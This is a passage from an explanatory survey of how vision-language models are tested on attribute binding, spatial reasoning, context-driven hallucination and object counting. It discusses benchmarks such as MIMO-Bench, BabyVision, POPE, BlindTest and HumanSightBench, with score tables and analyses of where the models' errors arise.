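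They then cropped the photographs closely around the target and asked for the colour of the object shown. For LLaVA-1.5, the model that misbound most, the misbinding rate on these questions fell from 34% to 15% and accuracy rose from 48% to 68%. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus did not improve, and their misbinding rates rose slightly.

Even with the crops, which showed little of the other objects, 9% to 16% of answers matched the colour of another object in the group. Some crops contained part of a neighbour, but some of the matching answers were probably misread colours that matched by chance. The same must be true of some apparent misbindings in the full photographs. No model got more than 72% of the crops right, far below the near-perfect colour scores on white backgrounds. Shadows and disagreements about colour names may account for part of the difference.

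Xu and colleagues also had the five open models list every object in the group with its colour before answering. This cut InternVL3's misbinding rate from 14.0% to 9.7% and MiniCPM's from 19.0% to 15.5%. LLaVA-1.5 handled the longer instructions poorly, and its accuracy fell from 54% to 32%.

The misbinding rate includes both cases where the model looks at the wrong car and cases where it swaps the colours of two cars. Cropping prevents both errors, so researchers have to mark the target and leave its neighbours in view to tell them apart.

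### MIMO-Bench: attributes in crowded scenes

*What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) ran this test in far more crowded scenes. Its benchmark, MIMO-Bench, has 3,402 multiple-choice questions about attributes and 400 counting questions. Some of the images are photographs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the others. The target has an average of 47.7 same-category distractors, compared with 4.0 in Ref-Adv. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the higher one comes from an automatic detector that also counted objects nobody would confuse with the target.

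In such scenes, picking out one object takes a complicated phrase. One phrase identifies a woman by her distance from a second person, whom it identifies by distance from a third, who is near a trolley with a pink poster. Mundra and colleagues measure this complexity by counting visual subtasks, which are the phrase's attributes, its relations between objects, and the objects it mentions without an attribute. "The red mug beside the kettle" has three: red, beside and kettle. The phrases in MIMO-Bench average about 9.6 subtasks.

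GPT-5 scored highest of the models on attributes in the real photographs, with 52.8%. Always choosing the most common answer to each type of question would score 34.3%, and six people who had not worked on the benchmark scored 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 46.5% and 45.5% on the photographs but 71.8% and 73.0% on the generated images, where no other model came close. Changing the answer options and their order didn't remove this advantage, and Mundra and colleagues treat it as an unexplained anomaly. They ran both Gemini models at low reasoning effort for these results and tested no newer models, so the scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

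Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question correctly for a third of the target objects, and most other models did so for fewer than a tenth.

When models gave a pillow the wrong attributes, they were probably often describing another pillow. They were wrong about a pillow's type 26% of the time, but about its colour 78% of the time and its pattern 75%. This fits the explanation, because another pillow will often be the same type but will seldom be the same colour. Other evidence also suggests that misreading isn't the main problem, since colour is the attribute that CLIP and SigLIP recognise almost perfectly on isolated objects, and the answer options left out colours that looked too much like the right one.

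### Marking, hiding and cropping

To find out where the errors arise, Mundra and colleagues changed the images or the instructions for a subset of 800 attribute questions. The table shows the effect on three open models, in percentage points.

| Change | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-14B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (accuracy, %) | 39.2 | 36.1 | 39.2 |
| A mark on the target replaces the phrase | +25.5 | +13.2 | +6.0 |
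| Grey covers everything outside a window around the target | +16.9 | +17.1 | +7.9 |
| An image generator paints over similar objects outside that window | 0.0 | +18.4 | +5.5 |
| The model chooses a region, then sees only that region | +0.9 | +16.9 | +2.1 |
| The model writes a chain of thought | +4.0 | +4.0 | +7.0 |

Marking the target raised the scores of all 11 models in this comparison, by 15.5 points on average and by more when the phrase was more complicated. A large share of the errors therefore came from failing to find the object the phrase described. But even with the mark, no model scored more than about 65%. The remaining errors probably include misread attributes and swaps, although the mark itself may also have caused some of them.

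In a related check, six small open models had to choose the target from four marked boxes and answer the attribute question. They chose the right box 50% to 68% of the time. When they did, they answered the attribute question correctly in 35% to 53% of cases, compared with 29% to 44% when they chose the wrong box. Finding the object helped less than one might expect, but harder scenes may make both tasks harder, so these figures don't isolate the effect of finding it.

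Greying out everything outside a window centred on the target hid most of the distractors without changing the target's size. The gains were large, but the window also revealed the target's location. Painting over only the similar objects reveals less about the location, and it still raised the scores of five models by an average of 7.9 points. This is better evidence that the distractors themselves cause errors.

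The models seem to fail for different reasons. Qwen3-VL-8B gained most when the target was marked and nothing when similar objects were removed, so its main weakness was probably in following the phrase to the right object. InternVL3-14B gained more when similar objects were removed than when the target was marked, which suggests that crowding is the bigger problem for it. Removing objects by painting over them sometimes leaves visual flaws, so differences of a few points mean little.

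Cropping the image around the target, while keeping every object the phrase mentions, raised the average accuracy of 13 open models on the full benchmark from 39.5% to 48.9%. Cropping enlarges the target relative to the frame and removes distractors. Accuracy was still well below the same models' 76.2% average on three ordinary benchmarks, so crowding and small objects explain only part of their difficulty.

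Models can also choose the crop themselves. This improved accuracy for all seven models that tried it, but by less than a point for one and 16.9 points for another. Asking six models twice without cropping raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on average, so the second attempt alone doesn't explain the larger gains. A model that can't find the target will often crop it out. Accuracy was about 49% when the chosen region closely matched the target's box and 39% when it barely overlapped it.

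Chain-of-thought prompting improved scores less reliably than the table suggests. Of eight models told to think step by step, only the two InternVL models in the table clearly improved. Qwen3-VL-8B's gain was within the margin of error, and the other five models' scores changed by between −2 and +1 points. Models with built-in reasoning also had mixed results, as more reasoning raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's attribute score by 3.6 points but left Gemini 3.1 Pro's almost unchanged.

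### Counting the objects that match

The counting questions in MIMO-Bench also require the model to match objects to a description, for example "plants on the topmost shelf". Near misses get partial credit. There are ten limits for the relative error, from 50% down to 5%, and the score is the share of limits that the error is below. If there are ten plants and the model counts eight, the error is 20%, which is below six of the limits, so the score is 60%.

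Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of the models on real photographs, at 56.7%, while people scored 87.7%. When no object matched the description, the models answered zero only a third of the time and counted about one object too many on average, presumably because they included distractors that met part of the description. When ten objects matched, they counted about three too few.

Mundra and colleagues also asked the models to count the objects in a whole scene and in each of its parts. Each model's total for the scene was, on average, lower than the sum of its counts for the parts. For example, a model might count three pillows on the sofa and four on the armchair but only five in the whole room.

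### Attributes that remain little tested

Most of this evidence concerns colour. Xu and colleagues tested only colour, and they warn that misbinding rates may differ for materials, textures, shapes, actions and states. MIMO-Bench covers more attributes. Models failed on 43% of its questions about the material of plant pots and 32% of those about the shape of pillows, so both were easier than colour in these scenes. The materials in *AVA-Bench*, such as wool and aluminium foil, appear only in close-ups without other objects, so its texture scores don't measure binding.

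State is tested less than colour or material. GroundingME sometimes uses an object's state to identify it, but the model only has to draw a box around the object. Mundra and colleagues begin their paper with a question about a defect on a bottle, but their published attribute lists for people, plants, lamps and utensils omit damage and whether a container is full or empty. A model's score on colour or pattern is weak evidence of whether it can tell which of eight mugs has a chipped rim, because a chip may cover only a few pixels while a colour covers the whole mug.

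## What do models get wrong about a scene as a whole?

A model may find every object in a photograph of a kitchen and identify every colour correctly, yet still make an error of arrangement, such as placing the kettle on the wrong side of the sink. It may also make an error of context, in which it relies more on the setting than on what the image shows of an object. For example, it may report a toaster that isn't there because kitchens usually have one.

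### Position, depth and viewpoint

Left and right are the simplest case. A mug is left of a kettle in the image if its patches lie in lower-numbered columns. Depth takes more inference because a photograph doesn't record distances, so the model has to rely on cues. A nearer object hides part of a farther one, usually stands lower in the frame, and looks larger than a farther object of the same size. Questions about someone else's viewpoint also require the model to work out which way that person faces. If a woman in the photograph faces the camera, the mug by her left hand is on the right side of the image. Mai and colleagues found that image encoders often get the direction a person faces wrong.

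*What's "Up" with Vision-Language Models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) tested how well models recognise position alone, using photographs of the same household objects in different arrangements, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. BLIP, an early model that came close to human accuracy on a standard test of questions about photographs, was right 56% of the time, compared with 99% for people.

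BLINK (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was one of three benchmarks that year that widened the range of questions. It turned 14 classic computer-vision problems into 3,807 multiple-choice questions. In one task, the model sees two marked points on a photograph and chooses the one closer to the camera. In another, it sees two views of a scene and judges whether the camera moved left or right. A caption wouldn't help with either task. People scored 95.7%, while GPT-4V, then OpenAI's strongest VLM, scored 51%. Guessing would score 38%.

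*Cambrian-1* (Tong, Brown and colleagues, 2024) introduced CV-Bench, a set of 2,638 questions derived from the labels of existing datasets. The two-dimensional questions concern counts and relative positions in the image. The three-dimensional ones ask which of two objects is nearer to the camera or to a third object. GPT-4V scored 64% on the two-dimensional questions and 74% on the three-dimensional ones. Coloured boxes mark the objects in the three-dimensional questions, which removes most of the need to locate them and may explain why GPT-4V didn't score lower on them.

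VSI-Bench, from *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), uses 288 videos of indoor spaces instead of single images. The model has to combine many partial views to answer questions such as whether the fridge would be to the left or right of someone standing by the stove and facing the table. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 45%, while people scored 79% on a subset. Yang and colleagues attributed about 70% of the Gemini errors they examined to spatial reasoning, such as relating positions or switching viewpoint, rather than to failures to recognise objects. Having the model first place the objects on a grid, like a floor plan, raised its accuracy on relative distances by 10 points, but ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered its average score.

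Models have improved a lot since then. GPT-4V scored 61% in 2024 on RealWorldQA, a test that uses photographs of everyday scenes. Qwen reports that its open model Qwen3.8-27B scores 85.9% on the same test. The model scores 65.5% on ERQA, which tests the kind of understanding a robot needs of its surroundings.

To build *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in October 2025 for questions that people find easy but leading chatbots got wrong. Spatial reasoning was the most common type among the 235 questions they kept. Only about 43 of the 235 pair an image with a written answer, and on these Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7%. Since the students chose questions that models failed, accuracy on everyday questions is probably higher.

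### BabyVision: puzzles that children can solve

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from children's textbooks and tests of visual development. Its 388 questions cover 22 types in four families: spotting fine differences, following lines, spatial perception and recognising visual patterns. The spatial questions include counting stacked blocks when some are hidden, choosing how a structure looks from another side, and predicting how folded paper will look. Two experts had to agree that each answer was unambiguous and came mainly from the image.

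Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. In January 2026, the highest-scoring model was Gemini 3 Pro with 49.7%. GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On the spatial tasks, Gemini scored 53.7% and the adults 94.7%. Counting stacked blocks was hardest for the models. The adults made no mistakes on it, while Gemini, the best of the models, was right 20.5% of the time. Gemini did much better at choosing the view from another side, scoring 66.7%.

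Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each age group. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school and the test was short, so the comparison with particular ages is rough.

These scores went out of date within months. In July 2026, Kimi (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, published BabyVision results for models that could run Python code. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, within four points of the adults' score, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.9% and Kimi K3 at 85.7%.

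However, code changes what the test measures. A model with Python can enlarge part of a puzzle, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or trace a line, and the adults had no such help. Qwen3.8-27B scored 85.6% with code and 65.7% without it, according to Qwen. Qwen3.7-Plus gained only about six points from code, scoring 70.4% against 64.7%. Even without code, Qwen3.8-27B did much better than Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, which scored 28.9%. The questions have been public since January, and developers may have trained newer models on similar puzzles.

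### Counting coloured blocks in three dimensions

In October 2026, researchers published a more controlled study of three-dimensional reasoning. A program built each object from 10 to 15 connected cubes in 4 to 12 colours and drew it from two opposite sides. It gave neighbouring cubes distinct colours of similar brightness, such as green and gold. Because the program set the position and colour of every cube, the researchers could ask several related questions about the same object and check each answer exactly.

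The study used 13 tasks, some with scenes of boxes and cylinders instead of cubes. It tested 12 open models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, GLM and Kimi families, along with GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thirty volunteers answered one question from each task. Averaged over the tasks, people scored 70.0% and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 51.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 36.7%.

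Some models did better than the volunteers at judging whether an object would fit into a container, and whether it had a column above a given height. But when asked how many cubes of each colour an object contained, the volunteers were right 93.3% of the time and the best model 7.2%. An answer counted as correct only if every number was right. The open models gave the right number for a colour in the object about a third of the time. If an object has eight colours and the errors are independent, a model with that accuracy would get all eight right about once in 8,000 attempts. To match the volunteers, it would need to be right about 99% of the time on each colour.

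The researchers first checked whether the long answer was the problem by asking about one colour at a time. Accuracy barely changed, from 32.5% to 33.2%. They then ran a series of tests on Qwen3.5-27B. In one, they showed the same cubes as separate flat tiles, so that nothing was hidden and the model had no views to combine. In another, they trained the model on 800 examples of the counting task, changing only its language model and not the image encoder.

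| Counting the cubes of every colour | All counts correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, two views of the object | 3.0 |
| The same, treating gold and yellow as one colour | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, flat tiles | 52.4 |
| The same, treating gold and yellow as one colour | 89.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training, two views | 68.6 |

On the flat tiles, most of the remaining errors were confusions between gold and yellow, which are errors of attribute recognition. In the two views of the object, treating the two colours as one made little difference, so the difficulty came mainly from the three-dimensional presentation. The comparison can't separate the effects of hidden cubes, combining two views and the different layout.

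The researchers then asked the trained model which colours were most common in each object. The answer follows directly from the counts, yet the model was right only 35.0% of the time when it answered from the images. When the researchers gave it its own earlier counts as text, it was right 74.2% of the time. Some of those counts were wrong, but for objects the model had counted perfectly, it scored 99.4% from the text and 40.8% from the images.

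These two figures apply to one model, Qwen3.5-27B, after training on one task. That training taught it to produce a list of counts, but not to use the counts for other questions. The gap therefore doesn't show that VLMs in general reason this much better from text than from images. The other evidence for inconsistency is weaker but covers more models. Without any special training, the 12 open models' answers about the most common colours agreed with their own counts for 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% by chance. For the trained model, at least, a simple remedy is to have it write down the counts before it answers.

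Longer reasoning helped with some tasks, raising accuracy at counting different colours by about 14 points on average across the open models. But when counting the total number of cubes, two of the larger models did worse the longer they reasoned. Their average accuracy fell from 37.4% without reasoning to 19.8% with the largest reasoning allowance. The researchers read 44 chains of thought that led to wrong answers and found that 42 contained a misreading of the image. Models usually continued from the misreading without correcting it.

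The study also shows that the form of a question can inflate a score. When the researchers offered five options for the total number of cubes and always listed the correct answer third, the open models' scores rose by an average of 39 points. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on this version without seeing the images, by choosing the third option every time.

### Why models get the arrangement wrong

Chen and colleagues attribute many of the failures on BabyVision to the models' reliance on language. A person can follow a tangled line with their eyes, but a VLM describes it in words, such as "curves down, then left", and at a crossing the description may fit two lines equally well. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro had to follow lines from three pieces of rubbish to their bins, but it lost track at a crossing and swapped two of the endpoints.

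Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions for three image generators, which answer by drawing. The best of them, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes. If the main obstacle for VLMs were putting images into words, models that answer by drawing should do better, so these results give that explanation little support. They don't refute it, because image generators differ from VLMs in other ways.

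The study of coloured cubes offers a different account, in which information about the colours reaches the language model but the model fails to use it. The researchers trained probes to recover the colour counts from the visual tokens that enter Qwen3.5-27B's language model. The probes got every count right for 65.0% of objects, compared with 3.0% for the model itself. The comparison favours the probes, because they had 800 training examples and the model had none. But when the model received the same examples, it reached 68.6% with its encoder unchanged, which supports the researchers' account.

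The choice of probe also affects the conclusion. Simpler probes, which averaged the vectors of all patches and had only about 100 objects to learn from, recovered the full counts for at most 3.5% of objects. That result alone would have suggested that the encoder had lost the information. The two accounts may both be right for different tasks, since the visual tokens may preserve a set of colour counts but not the exact course of a thin line.

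A third account concerns attention. If zᵢ is the model's score for how relevant image patch i is, the patch's share of the attention that goes to the image is

wᵢ = exp(αzᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αzⱼ)

where α is normally 1. A larger α concentrates attention on a few patches, and a smaller one spreads it out. In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that open models answered spatial questions correctly more often when their attention fell on the objects in question. They then raised α when a model was confident and lowered it when it wasn't, which improved accuracy by up to 50 points on some tests. Since they changed nothing else, attention must be a cause of some errors. It can't be the only one, because a model can attend to the right mug and still misjudge its distance.

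Researchers also disagree about how a model represents position. Cui and colleagues' results point to the encoder's position code, while those of Schaumlöffel and colleagues point to the order of the visual tokens. Kamath and colleagues point to training data, having found few reliable examples of spatial relations in a large collection of web images and captions. This is probably because people seldom write "left of" in a caption when the photograph already shows it.

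### When the setting suggests the answer

Context usually helps recognition. A blurred metal shape on a stove is probably a kettle, and the same shape in a garage is probably something else. In terms of probability, the odds that a kettle is present are

(odds in this kind of scene) × (how much likelier the visible evidence is with a kettle than without)

Suppose a model is asked whether a photograph of a kitchen shows a kettle, and four out of five kitchens have one in view, so the odds are 4 to 1. If the only other evidence is a patch of the image that is three times as likely to appear without a kettle, the odds fall to 4 to 3, and "yes" is still the better guess. Now suppose there really is a kettle on a bathroom shelf, where the odds are 1 to 99. Even if the patch is 20 times as likely to appear with a kettle, the odds rise only to 20 to 99, and the better guess is "no". VLMs don't calculate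 these odds explicitly, but training on typical photographs rewards answers that follow the same pattern. Letting the setting decide the answer is reasonable when the evidence is poor, but not when the object is clearly visible or clearly absent. The expectation comes from the rest of the image, not from a memorised fact about a familiar object, such as the number of rows on a chessboard.

POPE, the standard test for reporting absent objects, comes from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023). It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 photographs with labelled objects. Each photograph gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The test has three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

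- **Random:** any object that isn't in the photograph.
- **Popular:** the objects most common in the whole dataset.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear together with those in the photograph, such as a fork when there is a plate and a knife.

InstructBLIP, the most accurate of the early VLMs in the test, scored 89% on the random version, 83% on the popular one and 72% on the adversarial one. The questions about present objects are the same in all three, so the drop comes from the choice of absent objects. The drop from 89% to 83% reflects how common those objects are in general, and the drop from 83% to 72% reflects their association with the rest of the scene. The first LLaVA scored about 50% on every version because it answered "yes" almost every time, a bias towards agreement that has little to do with context.

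POPE relies on complete labels. If the people who labelled a photograph overlooked a fork beside the plate, a model that correctly reports the fork loses a point. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked the labels and found enough errors to change the ranking of models.

POPE also can't show whether models overlook objects in unusual places, because it doesn't select for such objects. *ORIC* (2025) tests for this error and for reports of objects that are absent. For questions with the answer "yes", it uses a language model to pick out objects that don't fit the rest of the scene. For questions with the answer "no", it uses CLIP to find absent objects that would fit the scene well. VLMs that do well on ordinary recognition made many more mistakes of both kinds on *ORIC*.

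Photographs with unusual objects may be harder for other reasons, such as the object's size or angle. A stricter test keeps the object and changes only its surroundings. *VLM Reality Check* includes this test, and all 21 of its models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost accuracy when the background was swapped. The size of the effect in recent models is still uncertain, because one table in the paper shows no model losing more than 22.7 points, while another gives an average loss of 32.4 points across all models.

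## How is counting tested, and how well do models count?

Researchers often test models' vision with counting questions because the answer is a single number that is easy to check, and counting correctly requires finding every object, telling it apart from the others and including it exactly once. A wrong number doesn't show which step failed, so many tests change one feature of the images at a time and record how the answers change.

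### Kinds of counting test

Some tests use ordinary photographs. TallyQA (Acharya, Kafle and Kanan, 2019) mixes simple questions, such as "How many dogs are there?", with complex ones that depend on an attribute or a relation, such as "How many dogs are lying down?" FSC-147, a standard test for specialised counting programs, covers many kinds of object, often in large numbers.

Photographs differ in many ways at once, so other tests use images drawn by a program. The exact number of objects is then known, and the program can recolour them without moving them. Some tests also hide objects, as BabyVision does with its stacked blocks. Others add a condition, as in the MIMO-Bench question about how many plants are on the topmost shelf. A wrong answer to such a question may come from misjudging the condition rather than miscounting.

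The question also has to define what to count. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (Owusu and Sheshappanavar, 2026) gives the example of a traffic photograph in which "vehicles", "parked cars" and "moving cars" have different correct counts.

### Exact matches and near misses

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of answers that equal the true number. Relative error measures how far off an answer is as a fraction of the true number:

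relative error = |answer − true number| / true number

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two models each count the mugs on three shelves:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for 10 mugs | 10 | 9 |
| Answer for 20 mugs | 20 | 19 |
| Answer for 40 mugs | 20 | 39 |
| Exact matches | 67% | 0% |
| Mean relative error | 17% | 6% |

Model A scores better on exact match and Model B on relative error. Model B would be better for estimating stock but useless for checking that a box holds exactly 20 mugs. Some studies instead report the mean absolute error, the average number of objects by which the answers are off. It is 6.7 for Model A and 1 for Model B. Images with many objects tend to contribute most of this error.

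None of these measures shows whether a model counted the right objects, because missed objects and wrongly included ones can cancel out.

### BlindTest and later models

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested VLMs on simple drawings of lines, circles and other shapes. Five of the seven tasks in its benchmark, BlindTest, involve counting: the crossings between two lines, overlapping shapes, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the paths between two stations on a simplified underground map. In the other two, the model judges whether two circles overlap and identifies which letter in a word is circled.

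The four models in the main test averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing and an expected 100% for people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 78%. The models could count circles that were well apart, but when five to nine circles overlapped, as in the Olympic logo, they were right only 39% of the time on average. GPT-4o also made more errors in the two-circle task when the circles were close together. It was right 18% of the time when the gap was a twentieth of their diameter and 96% of the time when it was half the diameter. An appendix to *Vision language models are blind* reports that the open model LLaVA-OneVision improved with size, from 19% with half a billion parameters to 46% with 72 billion.

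These results are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2025, the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gave scores of 92.1% for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, 84.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.4% for GPT-4o. In 2026, Qwen published scores of up to 97.0% in a comparison released with its Qwen3.5-27B model. The rise is weaker evidence that models have become better at counting in general, because developers can easily generate similar drawings and train on them.

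### One type of shape or several

*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) tested counting with shapes that don't overlap. Images in its benchmark, VLMCountBench, show black outlines of similarly sized triangles, squares and circles on a white background. Each image has one, two or three types of shape, with 1 to 20 of each, and the model has to give a separate number for each type. Guo and colleagues tested eight models and concluded that VLMs count reliably when there is one type of shape but fail when types are mixed.

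The models' counts are reliable only as approximations. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, gave the exact number for 60% of images with one type of object, with a mean relative error of 4%. With three types, it got 45% of the individual counts exactly right, and its relative error was 7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of exact counts fell more sharply, from 58% to 30%, and its relative error rose from 4% to 13%. Each type is scored separately, so if the errors are independent, a model that gets 45% of the counts right will get all three right in about 9% of images.

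The drop may be due to the number of shapes in the image rather than the mixing of types. Each type adds 1 to 20 shapes, so an image with three types has about 31 shapes on average, compared with about 10 for an image with one type.

*Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that variety in shape can even help models count. Its benchmark, SolidCount, has computer-generated images of 8 to 40 solid objects, such as cubes and spheres. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact total for 70% of the images with mixed shapes but only 53% of those where all objects had the same shape. The model had to give only one total per image, not a count for each type of object. Differences in shape may help a model keep track of which objects it has already counted, while sorting the objects into types adds a chance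 of error.

The effect of colour varied between models. When Guo and colleagues gave the shapes random colours, GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V became more accurate, but Ernie 4.5 and Qwen2.5 became less accurate. In SolidCount, mixed colours helped Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, though GPT-5's accuracy rose only from 20% to 24%.

Guo and colleagues also told the models to count the left half of the image, then the right half, and add the results. Most models scored lower than before, and Qwen2.5 fell from 60% to 47%. However, the baseline scores are the same as those for images with one type of shape. If they also tested the new instructions on images with several types, part of the drop comes from those images being harder.

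### How number, texture and wording change the error

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested models on images of up to 50 objects in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025). They started with black circles on a white background, then changed one property at a time, such as the colour of the objects or the texture of the background, without moving the objects. With the plainest wording, the four main models, all open, gave the exact number only 9% to 27% of the time, depending on the model and the set of images.

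The models' errors grew with the number of objects. The table gives the mean relative error, in percent, on images where only the objects' colour varied.

| Number of objects | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-9B | Kimi-VL-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| 10–19 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| 20–29 | 18.2 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| 30–39 | 22.3 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
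| 40–50 | 39.5 | 14.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

An error of 39.5% on an image with 45 objects means the answer is off by about 18. Hou and colleagues note that when people estimate a number at a glance, their error stays at roughly the same percentage of that number. These models' percentage errors rose with the number of objects, although the larger Qwen model's levelled off above 30.

Plain colours had little effect on counting error, but some textures increased it greatly. The models were off by 7% to 10% on average when the objects were plain green, and by 36% to 80% when they were cross-hatched. Dots in the background also made some models less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had a relative error of 56% on dotted backgrounds and 9% on plain black ones.

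The wording of the question mattered most when the background had a texture. The plainest version was to count the "distinct objects" in the image. When the question also named the objects' colour, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error on these images fell from 64% to about 21%, and Kimi's from 45% to about 10%. The higher error may be partly due to the plain wording, which leaves unclear whether a dot or a bubble in the background counts as an object.

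More detailed questions lowered accuracy when the texture was on the objects themselves. When the question named the objects' pattern, colour and shape, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave the exact number 13% of the time, down from 24% with the plain wording, and the other three models also became less accurate. All the objects in an image looked the same, so the extra words gave the model more conditions to check without narrowing down what to count.

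Sengupta and colleagues also tested the thinking versions of Qwen and Kimi, which write a chain of thought. On images with more than ten objects, Qwen's thinking version often reasoned without end and gave no usable number. Kimi's thinking version usually answered but was less accurate than the ordinary one. On coloured backgrounds, its relative error was 42% for images with more than ten objects, compared with 13% for the ordinary version. These are small models from 2025, so the results may not hold for the much stronger reasoning models of late 2026.

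### Specialised counters and the benefit of locating first

Long before VLMs, researchers built programs that only count objects. Some detect each object and count the detections. Others estimate the density of objects in each part of the image and add up the densities. Sengupta and colleagues state that such programs consistently beat VLMs on controlled tests, but Hou and colleagues found otherwise. They compared four VLMs with three specialised counters on images with at most 40 objects. The table shows their results for photographs from FSC-147 and for the computer-generated images of SolidCount. "Mean error" is how many objects the answer was off by, on average.

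| System | FSC-147: exact (%) | FSC-147: mean error | SolidCount: exact (%) | SolidCount: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 | 2.4 | 80 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 3.4 | 61 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23 | 3.7 | 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 3.5 | 21 | 2.1 |
| T2ICount (specialised) | 38 | 3.7 | 3 | 68 |
| TFOC (specialised) | 14 | 7.8 | 3 | 192 |
| PseCo (specialised) | 1 | 31.8 | 6 | 254 |

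Gemini was the best system on both sets, but on photographs T2ICount gave the exact number more often than the other three VLMs did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PseCo, which counts every detection above a confidence threshold. Hou and colleagues used each VLM's best prompt but left PseCo's threshold untuned, because users often have no labelled images to tune it with. With a tuned threshold, PseCo's mean error on a separate set of FSC-147 photographs was 3.7, about the same as Qwen3-VL's.

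The specialised counters did so badly on SolidCount mainly because they counted the squares of the checkerboard background that appears in half of its images. They were prompted to count "geometric shapes", which include squares, so this mistake is partly a matter of interpretation. VLMs given the same prompt mostly ignored the background. According to Owusu and Sheshappanavar, several specialised counters also fail to limit their count to the kind of object named in the prompt when another kind is present.

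Specialised counters are probably still more accurate than VLMs when there are many objects. On FSC-147, every ten additional objects raised the VLMs' mean error by 2.4 to 3.2, but the counters' by only 1.0 to 2.3.

Hou and colleagues also tested a third set, FSCD-LVIS, and no system gave the exact number more than 4% of the time. They attribute this largely to the labels. In some photographs the edge of the frame cuts through objects, and in others it is unclear where one object, such as a log, ends and the next begins.

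Hou and colleagues tested three of the VLMs with three prompts, which asked the model to give only the total, to give each object its own label and then the total, or to draw a labelled box around each object and then give the total. On SolidCount, locating the objects first greatly improved Claude's accuracy and moderately improved Gemini's. Claude was off by an average of 0.6 objects with its best prompt and about 3 across all three prompts. A written list of boxes gives the model a record of what it has already counted, much as Molmo's pointing does.

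GPT-5 counted no better when it located the objects first. Oh and colleagues found that it drew poor bounding boxes, which may be the reason. On photographs from FSC-147, only Gemini improved, and only slightly. Qwen3-VL couldn't follow the instructions for the list, so it gave only totals.

### HumanSightBench: easy for people, hard for models

In November 2026, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, published 2,876 questions that people can answer easily and that models still often get wrong. Besides counting, they cover 20 other abilities, such as following a line, recognising a colour, reading text and judging which way something faces. Every question had to pass five checks:

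1. **Clarity:** the wording settles what to count, how to treat partly hidden objects and what form the answer should take.
2. **A unique answer:** only one answer is correct.
3. **Visual evidence:** the image alone supports the answer, without specialised knowledge.
4. **Human solvability:** three adults, working independently, all give the correct answer, with a limit of 60 seconds per question. They may zoom in but not edit the image.
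5. **No shortcut through text:** nobody can work out the answer from the question without the image.

Su and colleagues then removed questions that models already answered well. They tested eight models three times on each remaining question and used another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge whether each answer matched the correct one. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model solved in at least one attempt.

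| Model | All questions (2,876) | Counting (131) | Colour (156) | Orientation and viewpoint (108) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.6 | 27.5 | 65.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.9 | 22.9 | 69.2 | 56.5 |
| Seed-Evolving | 58.4 | 26.0 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.2 | 15.3 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.2 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.2 | 10.7 | 37.2 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (thinking) | 32.4 | 8.4 | 30.1 | 18.5 |
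| GLM-4.6V | 24.0 | 4.6 | 25.6 | 19.4 |

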